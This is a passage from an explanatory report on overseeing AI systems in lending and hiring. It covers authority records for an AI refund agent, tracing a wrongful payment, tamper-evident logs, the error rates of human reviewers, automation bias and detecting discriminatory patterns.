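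- which groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how human oversight will work
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The lender must send the results to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, and update any part that goes out of date. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment or one by the vendor. That saves work, but a vendor's assessment may not include the fact that this lender has many applicants with two jobs.

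None of the six parts covers why the lender chose the system or who approved it, so a lender could comply with all six articles and still have no authority record.

### A template for documenting oversight

Gaube and colleagues offer a template that describes in more detail how oversight will work. The organisation first describes the task's goals and risks, the AI system and its known failures, the people who use the system, and the organisational setting. For each layer of oversight, it then describes the overseers' purpose, tools, skills, authority and reporting lines. Finally, it describes how they will monitor the system, assess risks, make decisions and intervene.

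One of the four worked cases is a hiring system. Applicants record video answers, software transcribes them, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants gives each person a score from 0 to 100. According to the entry for known failures, poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and this can lower their scores. The later entries address that weakness. The hiring manager gets a tool that warns her about bad sound and transcription errors, and she may ignore the score and judge the applicant herself. A technician watches for shifts in the scores of different groups, and compliance officers judge whether the problems that colleagues report concern fairness.

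The completed template omits the entry for the overseers' authority, although elsewhere it allows both the technician and the compliance officers to stop the system. Each of them decides when to do so, with no set threshold, so a technician who sees scores falling for one group might reasonably wait for the compliance officers to act. Gaube and colleagues report that filling in the template exposed risks that people might otherwise have overlooked, but they filled it in themselves and did not measure whether it made oversight more effective.

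The template has no entry for who approved the system or when the approval ends. The lender could add these, or keep them in a separate authority record that refers to the template.

### An authority record for the refund agent

The lender's record might look like this, with invented figures:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| System | Refund agent, supplier's model version 2.1, refund policy version 3 |
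| Approved by | Chief executive, 20 December |
| Owner | Operations manager, who answers to the chief executive for the agent's conduct |
| Purpose | Correcting fees that the lender charged by mistake |
| Permitted actions | Read complaints and fee histories, refund fees, write to the customer; no delegation of payments |
| Limits | $500 per refund and per customer per month; $2,000 a day in total; payment only to the customer who complained |
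| Needs an officer's consent | Refunds to bank details that changed in the past week |
| Evidence relied on | A trial on 2,000 of last year's complaints, without payments; officers agreed with the agent on 1,930 |
| Known weaknesses | Chose the wrong customer's account in 9 trial cases, usually because of a shared surname; missed 2 of 14 deaths; saw few joint accounts |
| Condition of approval | The payment software must check that the recipient is the customer who complained |
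| Escalation | To a complaints officer the same day, if the complaint mentions a death, fraud or legal action, the amount exceeds a limit, or the account is unclear |
| Power to stop | Operations manager on duty, at once and without asking; only the chief executive may permit a restart |
| Changes | A new model ends the approval; a new refund policy needs the technical manager's written confirmation that it matches this record |
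| Review and expiry | Review on 1 June; permission ends on 30 June unless the chief executive renews it |

Managers will be most tempted to leave the entry on known weaknesses vague. At 400 complaints a day, nine wrong accounts in 2,000 comes to nearly two a day, even though the rate sounds negligible. Seeing that figure gave the chief executive a reason to insist on the recipient check. If a mix-up happens anyway, she can't claim that nobody could have foreseen it.

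The owner and the approver are different people here because the operations manager, who runs the agent daily, shouldn't renew her own permission. The record lists only roles, but the lender should add the names of the people who hold them, since a regulator may ask two years later who the operations manager was.

### Tracing a disputed refund

Suppose a customer complains on 3 March about $400 in mistaken fees. The agent writes to her that the money is on its way, but it never arrives. The lender should pay her straight away, and can then trace what happened:

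1. **The log.** At 14:12 the agent read her complaint, opened the account of another customer with the same surname and requested a $400 refund to that account. The payment went out a minute later.
2. **The permission in the software.** The log entry includes the number of the refund policy in force, version 4. That policy checked the amount, the currency and the stated reason, so the software correctly allowed the request under the rules it had.
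3. **The authority record.** The lender had permitted payment only to the customer who complained. Nobody with authority had allowed this refund, even though the software did.
4. **The approval.** The chief executive approved policy version 3, which checked the recipient. In February an engineer installed version 4 to add a new type of fee and left out the check. The file contains no confirmation from the technical manager.

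The lender can now ask the engineer to explain the omission and the technical manager to explain why version 4 went live without confirmation. The operations manager should explain why nobody noticed in the following weeks, since other customers have probably lost refunds in the same way.

Every step depends on a detail the lender could easily have failed to keep. If the log recorded only the amount, the refund would look ordinary. If it omitted the policy's version number, an investigator would look at the current settings, where somebody might already have restored the check. Without the authority record, the lender could see that the money went to the wrong person but might put all the blame on the agent's supplier.

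The trace doesn't show why the model opened the wrong account. The lender could ask the agent, but language models can produce plausible explanations that don't match what caused their behaviour. The agent's answer is at most a hypothesis for the supplier's engineers to test.

### How records go wrong

The change to version 4 made the authority record out of date, even though nobody had edited the record. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 30 experts in Valencia, notes that this is an old problem in software. Practitioners complain of obsolete, ambiguous and insufficient documentation, and studies of software projects show that documents easily become outdated as the code changes. This evidence comes from ordinary software, but documentation for AI systems is unlikely to stay more current when suppliers update their models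 often. The lender could set the payment software to block any policy whose number doesn't appear in a current authority record. If staff forgot to update the record, refunds would stop and somebody would soon notice.

People also write records after the event. A manager who approves a higher refund limit by phone on Friday and fills in the form on Monday may be honest, but by Monday she knows whether the refund caused trouble, which makes her account of the risks she considered less reliable. Each entry should therefore show both when the decision was made and when it was recorded. The AI Act appears to be stricter about logs. Data Governance Signal's *AGLedger founder argues AI Act Omnibus delayed Article 12 logging duty* reports that Michael Cooper, founder of the vendor AGLedger, argues that Article 12 requires automatic recording, so logs that a firm reconstructs later would not comply.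 His reading fits the wording of Article 12.

Somebody may also alter a record to hide a mistake. As a common safeguard, software gives each log entry a short code calculated from the entry and the code before it. If an engineer changes Tuesday's entry, its code changes too and no longer matches the one used to calculate Wednesday's. An engineer who controls the whole log could recalculate every later code, so the lender should send the latest code to an outside auditor each day. The auditor could then detect a change to an old entry, but not an entry that was false from the start.

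### Authority on paper and in practice

A record can be current, prompt and unaltered and still describe a practice that nobody follows. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) gives the example of a company whose regional director must approve discounts above 10%. The director is new, and sales staff still take difficult cases to her predecessor, whom they trust. They settle urgent deals by phone or email and complete the form later. The pricing software still lists the predecessor, so it would block the new director, whom the policy authorises. Sales and finance calculate discounts from different prices, so they can disagree about whether a deal exceeds 10%.

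Employees can work around such confusion because they know whom to ask. An AI agent that takes its permissions from the pricing software would follow the outdated list. The lender's authority record might name the operations manager as owner even though a senior engineer decides what the agent may refund, because only he understands the settings. A regulator who questioned the manager would learn very little about how the refund limits are set.

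Shariff, an independent researcher, represents each grant of authority with six elements:

AR = (Actor, Action, Object, Domain-Context, Justification-Chain, DNA-Coefficient)

The first five state who may do what, to what, in which part of the organisation and on what basis. The "DNA-Coefficient" is a score for the gap between authority on paper and in practice. Zero means that they match, and a separate label gives the direction of any difference. Shariff would calculate the score from three sources:

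- **Past decisions.** An analyst compares the official approver with the person who really decided, according to emails and notes.
- **Patterns of contact.** Data on meetings and messages show whom people consult.
- **Interviews.** Staff say whom they would ask about a borderline case.

Before anyone uses the score, a business manager must confirm that the written policy is current, an engineer that the evidence is complete, and a compliance or audit representative that the planned use is proportionate.

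Nobody has tested the measure. Shariff says a pilot is still being planned, and the score of 0.52 in the framework's sample record is only an illustration. It is unclear whether the three sources would agree or how a manager should respond to such a score. Analysing employees' messages is also intrusive, and Shariff accepts that in some countries a firm would have to consult its works council first.

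Comparing past decisions is useful even without a score. The lender could check who asked for each of the last thirty changes to the agent's limits, who agreed to it, and when. If the senior engineer decided twenty of them, the lender should either officially give him that authority and make him accountable for using it, or take the decisions back.

### How complete AI documentation is

The best evidence on how complete documentation is concerns documents that companies publish. *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the descriptions that developers attach to models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and most often left out the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation.

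*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored major developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average fell to about 40, from 58 the year before, though part of the fall may reflect changes in the questions asked and the companies scored. Developers disclosed especially little about training data and how people use the models after release.

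These gaps affect the lender because its authority record must include the evidence it relied on and the known weaknesses, and it needs information about evaluation and limitations to fill these in. When a supplier provides neither kind of information, the lender has to run its own trial.

Public documents, including published bias audits, are easier to count than internal ones, so the figures can't show how many firms keep authority records for their agents or how many of those records are accurate. A regulator could find out by asking a sample of lenders for the authority record for one recent payment.

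### Cost and privacy

Keeping records takes time that staff could spend on customers. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a European Commission estimate that complying with the Act adds €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of each system in certain high-risk cases. That estimate covers all the duties, including testing and risk management, so records alone cost less, though how much less is unknown.

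The authority record is probably the easiest of the three to keep. The refund agent's record fits on two pages, and the lender should do most of the work behind it anyway, such as the trial on old complaints. It also contains almost no personal information about customers. A lender with forty low-risk tools could reasonably cut the record for each to an owner, a purpose, the limits and an expiry date.

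Logs are more of a burden because they contain personal details about other people. At 400 complaints a day, six months of full logs would hold about 73,000 complaints, many of them mentioning illness, divorce or debt. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox, since the logging that makes a system accountable can also become a form of surveillance. Someone could steal the logs, or the lender's marketing department might search them for customers in financial difficulty.

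Jenkins and colleagues suggest keeping records in separate layers, limiting access by role, and setting different retention periods for routine data and for evidence. They would judge a design by whether managers, regulators, customers and courts can get answers to the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal details. For most refunds, the lender could keep the account numbers, amount, time, stated reason and version numbers for several years. It could let only complaints staff and investigators read the text of the complaint, and delete that text after six months.

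Deleting the text removes evidence that the lender may need later. If a customer complains in the eighth month that the agent ignored her bereavement, the lender can prove what it paid but not what she wrote. The lender can reduce this problem by keeping the text of every disputed or escalated case, along with a small random sample of the rest, and by telling customers how long they have to object.

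## What human reviewers can do about errors

Records can show the lender where a mistake came from, but usually only after it has harmed someone. A loan officer who reviews the scoring system's recommendations may stop a mistake before the applicant hears the decision. How many mistakes she stops depends on what she can see, how much time she has and how good the system already is.

### Four steps to a corrected mistake

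To correct a wrongful refusal, an officer has to get through four steps. The refusal stands if any of them fails.

1. **The mistake must be detectable.** If her screen shows only a score of 41 out of 100, nothing on it reveals that the system counted one wage out of two. She needs the application form or the payslips.
2. **She must notice it.** At thirty files an hour, she may never open the payslips.
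3. **She must judge it correctly.** The second job might end next month, so she has to decide whether the missing wage changes the answer.
4. **She must correct it in time.** The software has to let her change the decision before the letter goes out. With the refund agent, an officer who reads the log on Friday can't stop a payment that left on Tuesday.

Suppose that 80% of the system's mistakes are detectable, and that officers notice 70% of those, correctly judge 80% of the ones they notice, and correct 90% of those in time. Officers then correct about 40% of all mistakes (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9), so most remain even though officers do fairly well at every step. The overall rate also can't exceed the rate at the weakest step. If only 30% of mistakes are detectable from the screen, officers can't correct more than 30%, however much training they get.

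### The error rate after review

Reviewers also add errors, because they sometimes override a recommendation that was right. Three quantities determine the result:

- *e* is the AI system's error rate.
- *s* is the share of its errors that reviewers correct.
- *f* is the share of its correct outputs that reviewers wrongly override.

After review, two kinds of error remain. Reviewers miss a share 1 − *s* of the system's errors, which leaves e(1 − s). They also spoil a share *f* of its correct outputs, which adds (1 − e)f. So the error rate after review is:

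e(1 − s) + (1 − e)f

Suppose the lender's officers correct 40% of the system's errors and wrongly override 2% of its correct recommendations. The table shows the results over 100,000 loan decisions for a system that is wrong 5% of the time and one that is wrong 1% of the time.

| | System wrong in 5% of cases | System wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors the officers correct | 2,000 | 400 |
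| Correct recommendations they override | 1,900 | 1,980 |
| Errors after review | 4,900 (4.9%) | 2,580 (2.58%) |

With the weaker system, the officers remove slightly more errors than they add. With the better system, the same officers more than double the number of errors, because they have fewer mistakes to correct and more correct recommendations to wrongly overturn. Review reduces errors only if the system's error rate, e, is greater than f/(s + f), where s is the share of errors the officers correct and f is the share of correct recommendations they wrongly overturn. In this case, the threshold is about 4.8%.

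At three minutes a file, the review takes 5,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for three officers. With the weaker system, the review reduces the lender's errors by 100, or one for every 50 hours of work.

The formula counts all errors equally, which a lender might reasonably refuse to do. With the better system, the officers correct 400 errors and introduce 1,980, so their review is worthwhile only if the errors they correct are on average at least about five times as harmful as the ones they introduce. That could be true if most of the errors they correct are wrongful refusals and most of the ones they introduce are approvals of small loans that go unpaid. The formula also treats *s* and *f* as fixed, although both can change with the system. Officers who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one, which lowers *s*, but officers who know the system is good may also override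 it less, which lowers *f*.

### What 41 policies assume about reviewers

Governments often require a human reviewer without asking for figures like these. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals from around the world and found three approaches to oversight. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials may depart from the algorithm at their discretion. The other seven call for human involvement that is "meaningful".

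Green then compared each approach with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that the evidence supports none of them. Restrictions on solely automated decisions are the easiest to avoid, since an agency can add an official who approves everything. They also don't cover many of the most disputed uses, such as risk scores in criminal courts, where a judge already makes the final decision.

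Reviewers with discretion can accept too many of a system's outputs or override too many. Police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system believed them about three times as often as the matches were right, so their *s* in the formula was low. Judges in several parts of the United States have often overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, and so detained more people. Green treats this as a high *f*.

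The main aims of policies that require meaningful oversight are that reviewers can disagree with the algorithm, understand it, and weigh its advice against everything else they know. Green found problems with all three aims. People who are free to disagree tend to do so in the wrong cases. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and in one experiment people who could see how a model worked became worse at spotting its mistakes. Reviewers also give more weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises, often without realising it. In experiments with simulated court cases, a risk score made judges, law students and laypeople give risk more weight than other considerations.

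The case against discretion depends partly on what counts as an error. A judge who detains someone whom the algorithm would release may be biased or overcautious, but may also know of a threat to a witness that isn't among the algorithm's inputs. Green also cites a case in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's mistakes. The research therefore shows that human review is unreliable, but not that it always fails. This is a good reason to test review before depending on it.

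Green also objects that requiring human review reassures the public about a weak algorithm and gives the people who chose it someone else to blame, even if the reviewers are good at their job. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and the police chief called their work "sloppy". The chief had admitted that the system alone would misidentify people about 96% of the time. A vendor could similarly answer the applicant with two jobs by pointing out that a loan officer clicked "accept". Green would instead make agencies justify an algorithm, and any human review of it, to the public before using it.

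### When people and AI do better together

The largest body of evidence on what human reviewers can do about errors comes from experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed the results as Hedges' g, the gap between two groups in standard deviations, to allow comparison between tasks as different as reading scans and spotting fake reviews.

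| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people did better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI did better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually made better decisions with AI than without it, but when the AI system was better than they were, adding them usually made its decisions worse. Which finding matters depends on whether the alternative is a person alone or the system alone. If the law requires a person to decide on loans, the lender should compare its officers with and without the system, and the first row suggests that they will do better with it. If the lender could let the system decide alone and adds officers as a safeguard, the last row is more relevant, and it suggests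 that they could make the decisions worse.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. They illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which an AI system was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People sorting photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the system. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the system, which was still below the system's own 73%.

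The system's error rate was 27% in both tasks, so the formula can show how differently the participants used its advice. To reach 90% accuracy on the birds, they must have corrected at least 63% of the system's errors, even if they never spoiled a correct answer. To fall to 69% on the hotel reviews, they must have overridden at least 5% of its correct answers, and more if they corrected any errors. The lender therefore has to know how good its officers are at judging loans, because it can't use the system's accuracy to estimate how well they will review.

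The combination did worse in tasks where people chose between set options (an average effect of −0.27), and a loan decision is a task of this kind. Explanations and statements of the AI system's confidence made no significant difference on average, although much research has focused on them. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's output. Only three experiments divided the task beforehand, giving people and AI the parts each did better. Their average effect was positive (+0.22), but three experiments are too few to rule out chance.

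These experiments predate the language models in use today. Newer systems make fewer mistakes on many tasks, so there are probably more tasks now where AI does better than people and human review does harm. But reviewers may also be able to learn more than the experiments showed. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that the typical experiment gave people one session with about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on their answers. Only 10 papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers.

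When people got this feedback, the combination tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (+0.12), and when they didn't, it tended to do worse (−0.17). The difference was larger when the AI system also explained its output (+0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). This may be because explanations help only people who can find out when an explanation is wrong. However, none of the experiments compared the same task with and without feedback, so something else about the studies might account for the difference. The estimates for feedback are also uncertain enough that there may be no benefit.

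### The Swedish mammography trial

The best favourable evidence comes from a Swedish breast screening trial of about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues published its full results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*. The trial randomly assigned women to one of two procedures. In the usual one, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the system also marked suspicious areas on the riskiest images.

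Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could have been due to chance. Earlier results from the same trial showed that radiologists did 44% less reading with AI, according to a January report by the medical news site ecancer.

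The trial followed real patients long enough to count the cancers that screening had missed, which makes it much stronger evidence than an hour's experiment with students. It shows that screening with AI improved on the usual work of radiologists and took less of their time. It can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI system, because it had no group whose mammograms the system read alone.

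The division of work probably explains much of this. The AI system decided how much human attention each image should get, and radiologists decided whether to call the woman back. The radiologists saw the image itself, so they had a chance of catching the system's mistakes. One radiologist still read every low-risk image, so a woman whose score was wrongly low had one reader instead of two.

The lender could divide its officers' time in a similar way. Suppose the weaker scoring system makes 2,000 of its 5,000 errors in 10,000 files with some unusual feature, such as irregular income. If officers review only those files, with the same *s* of 40% and *f* of 2%, they correct 800 errors and add 160, a net gain of 640 for 500 hours of work. Reviewing all 100,000 files produced a net gain of only 100, because in the other 90,000 files the officers corrected 1,200 errors and added 1,740.

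This plan has two weaknesses. The first is that somebody has to choose the unusual files, and a system that treats one wage as total income won't flag the applicant with two jobs. The lender could use its application form, rather than the score, to pick out anyone who mentions a second employer. The second weakness is that decisions on files no officer sees would be solely automated, which Article 22 of the GDPR restricts. The Swedish approach suggests a compromise where one officer looks briefly at the ordinary files and spends most of her day on the unusual ones.

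### Why reviewers follow a machine they distrust

Reviewers miss errors partly because of automation bias, which takes two forms. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong advice despite contrary evidence. The loan officer makes a commission error by accepting a mistaken refusal even though the second payslip is in the file.

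*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students did a simulated flying task that required them to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others.

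Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six events that the aid did not announce, while students with it missed 2.44. When the aid gave wrong instructions, students followed them in 3.92 of six cases on average, although the correct reading was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. An employer who looked only at the totals would correctly conclude that the aid was a success, but would not learn how often people failed to catch its errors.

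The students with the aid underestimated it, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. So people can underrate a machine and still follow it when it is wrong, perhaps because following it saves the effort of checking. A sign above the loan officers' desks saying that the scoring system makes mistakes would therefore probably not be enough to prevent this.

Automation bias can have serious consequences even where AI clearly helps. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining mistakes.

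### Telling reviewers that they are accountable

If reviewers follow the machine to save effort, holding them accountable for their decisions should help, and some evidence supports this. In an experiment published in 2000 by Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, participants who expected to account for their performance made fewer errors of both kinds, according to a review of the research by Wilkins (2019), *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*. In a smaller experiment, described in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students used an automated aid to identify targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more mistakes than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

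Other results are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, tested professional pilots in simulated flights and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the experiment had imposed accountability, did check the automation more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may both check more and feel more accountable. An employer who requires people to explain their decisions can't easily make them feel accountable.

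*Check the box!*, a 2023 experiment on hiring, is closer to the lender's situation. Ninety-three people, most of them psychology students, used an AI dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. The dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one for each job, and participants could find these errors only by opening more detailed pages. The experimenters told one group that AI systems make errors and asked them to verify the assessments. They told another group that, under the GDPR, participants were responsible for the decision, had to verify the dashboard's assessment and would have to explain their reasoning afterwards. A control group got neither message.

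The message about responsibility had no significant effect on how much people checked or how well they chose. The warning about errors had a partial effect. In the first task, for example, people who received it opened about 15 of the most detailed pages, compared with 8 in the control group, but they didn't choose significantly better applicants. They thought they had chosen better, so asking reviewers may be an unreliable way to judge a review process.

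The experiment was a fairly weak test of accountability. All the groups picked more than four of the five right applicants on average, so there was little room to improve. People in experiments also tend to expect someone to evaluate them, so the control group may have felt accountable too. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how a loan officer makes decisions in her third year if nobody has questioned one since her first year.

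The results suggest that accountability can help, but that announcing it achieves little. What people have to account for may matter more. *Check the box!* cites earlier research in which performance improved when people had to answer for how they decided, but not when they had to answer for the outcome. An officer who has to show how she worked out an applicant's income has a reason to open the payslips. If she will only hear about loans that go unpaid, she has a reason to accept every refusal, because nobody will trace a bad debt to an applicant she turned away. If her manager checks only whether she finished thirty files an hour, she is accountable only for her speed.

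### What improves review

More time helps only if reviewers use it to look at the evidence. In the hiring experiment, people who spent longer on the detailed pages chose better applicants, but this was a correlation, and more conscientious people may do both. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave a dozen experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check how an AI system had marked 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the system tended to make, or to concentrate on borderline marks. These preferences are consistent with the calculation about unusual files, but the workshops show only what reviewers found useful, not whether it helped them catch more errors.

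An independent first judgement means the officer decides before she sees the system's recommendation. Green, who is sceptical about most remedies, accepts that this can improve results, and Berger and colleagues note that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements is a well-documented way to get better results than either alone. Suppose the system is wrong in 5% of cases, an officer working alone is wrong in 10%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are both wrong in only 0.5% of cases and disagree in 14%. If software sends the disagreements to a senior officer who gets 90% of them right, another 1.4% of all decisions will be wrong, for a total error rate of 1.9%.

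Over 100,000 loans, that would be 3,100 fewer errors than the system makes alone. If the officers' first judgements take three minutes each and the senior officer spends ten minutes on each disagreement, the work takes about 7,300 hours. That is nearly 50% more time than ordinary review takes, but only about two and a half hours for each error removed, compared with 50 hours in ordinary review.

The weak point is the assumption that the officer's mistakes are unrelated to the system's. If she reads the same broker's file as the system, she will miss the second wage for the same reason, and the two will agree on the wrong answer. To judge independently, she needs information from another source, such as payslips or a phone call to the applicant. She also has to record her decision before she sees the system's recommendation, because otherwise she may wait for it and agree.

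Training can teach reviewers where a system tends to fail. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends qualification standards for how well users understand a system. For the lender, this might mean showing officers fifty real files that the system got wrong, grouped by cause, before they review any on their own. But Green cites studies in which automation bias persisted after training and even after explicit instructions to verify the machine's output.

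Feedback may help where a single course doesn't, but loan officers get very little of it in their ordinary work. An officer who approves a loan may learn a year later that the borrower stopped paying, but one who refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Officers therefore have the least chance to learn from wrongful refusals, the mistake that harmed the applicant with two jobs. The lender can partly fix this by telling officers about every refusal it reverses after a complaint, and why.

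It can create the rest by testing its reviewers. *Check the box!* suggests deliberately putting errors into a system's recommendations and pointing out the ones reviewers miss, which measures their performance and keeps them alert. The lender could take old files on which two senior officers agreed after careful review, change some of the recommendations to wrong ones, and mix the files into the daily work. It must make sure that no letter goes to a real applicant as a result.

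These tests would also give the lender its own values for *s* and *f*. If an officer corrects 40 of 100 planted errors, her true correction rate is probably between 30% and 50%. If she overrides 10 of 500 correct recommendations, her true rate of mistaken overrides is probably between 1% and 4%. With ranges this wide, the lender can't tell whether her review does more good than harm if the system is wrong in 5% of cases. Pooling ten officers' results would narrow the ranges a good deal.

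Counting overrides takes less work than such a test but can't replace it. Some official guidance treats a decision as effectively automated if reviewers almost always agree with the machine, which might tempt a manager to set a target for overrides. The officers in the example override 2,380 of every 100,000 recommendations from the better of the two scoring systems, which makes them look attentive, but 83% of those overrides are wrong. An officer who made no mistakes would override only 1,000, and a manager with a target might fault her for overriding too few.

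## What oversight can do about bias

A lender can plant errors to measure how many of the system's mistakes an officer misses, but this test doesn't show whether those mistakes fall mostly on one group of applicants. Bias is usually a pattern across many decisions, and an officer sees one decision at a time. She can notice in a single file that the system left out the wage from an applicant's second job. But if most applicants with two jobs are women, the same mistake also lowers the approval rate for women, and she can't see that from any single file.

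A lender's decisions can be biased even when no single decision is a mistake. Many applicants fall close to the passing score, where a careful officer could reasonably decide either way. If the lender approves 50% of such applicants from one group and 40% of equally qualified applicants from another, it can still defend each refusal separately. An applicant can't see the pattern because she knows only about her own case. Few people have as many decisions to compare as Derek Mobley, who sued the software company Workday after more than 100 job rejections.

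### How long a gap stays hidden

Suppose a loan officer decides on 20 applicants a week from the smaller group. She would approve about eight of them at an approval rate of 40%, and about ten at 50%. But even at 50%, chance alone would produce eight or fewer approvals in about a quarter of weeks, so she can learn almost nothing from one bad week.

The number of cases she needs from each group is roughly:

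n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For rates of 50% and 40%, n is about 385. The officer would need about 96 working days, or more than four months, to see that many applicants from the smaller group. Even with perfect records, she would have a one-in-five chance of missing the gap. To detect a gap of five points (50% and 45%), she would need about 1,560 cases from each group, or about a year and a half of work.

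Ten officers who pooled their records would reach 385 cases in about ten working days, so the job suits an analyst in charge of systemic oversight. She also has to decide which applicants are equally qualified, and the missing wage can mislead her too. If she compares women and men with the same recorded income, women whose second wage the system missed will look poorer than they are. The decisions to refuse them will seem justified, and she will miss the gap that the error caused.

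### Professionals with fair and discriminatory advice

Officers who can't see a pattern of bias might still reduce it by judging each case on its merits. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this idea in an experiment with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose between the two applicants in 12 pairs (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

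The applicants were members of the public who had already spent five minutes adding up numbers and decided how much to return of a small loan that tripled in value. Hiring professionals earned more if they picked someone who had completed many sums, and banking professionals earned more if they picked someone who had returned a lot of money. Both groups saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score.

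One group of 460 professionals chose without AI. Another 477 received recommendations from a "generic" system that used gender and nationality. It favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The other 474 received recommendations from a "fair" system that used neither. The researchers told the professionals which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

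The professionals followed both systems equally often. Even when a system strongly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The advice still shifted their choices:

| Advice | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair system | No clear preference | Still favoured Germans |
| Generic system | Favoured men, at least among male professionals | Favoured Germans more strongly |

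The fair system therefore reduced gender bias by removing a preference for women. Accounts of the generic system differ slightly. The conference paper reports an overall bias against women, whereas the full report on the experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), finds the reversal mainly among male professionals.

The preference for Germans probably persisted under the fair system because the professionals already held it. People who had said beforehand that they preferred one gender or nationality tended to choose candidates from that group, and AI advice didn't change this tendency. The professionals also rated the two systems as equally fair, although they knew which one they had. An employer therefore can't rely on the users of a system to report that it discriminates.

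The task was artificial, so the result is limited evidence about loan officers. Few people could guess how fast a stranger adds numbers from her age and income, and professionals without AI did no better than chance. Officers with real loan files may have better grounds for departing from a recommendation. But the experiment did reproduce a real financial pressure to accept discrimination, because the generic system's advice was worth more money than the fair system's.

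Interviews with 13 volunteers from the experiment suggest that this pressure is familiar. They generally put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and one said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most did not know whether their employer had an organised way to prevent discrimination. They believed they were better than AI at judging individual cases, but they wanted guidance on when to override it and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common these views are, but an officer who thinks this way won't use her authority to override a discriminatory recommendation unless her employer makes clear that she should.

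### Shortlists that copied the system's bias

People followed AI much more closely in an experiment at the University of Washington. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people in the United States, who were paid online participants rather than professional recruiters, to shortlist candidates for jobs such as nurse practitioner and housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five résumés. One candidate was clearly unsuitable. The other four were about equally qualified men, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, whose names and student group memberships indicated their race.

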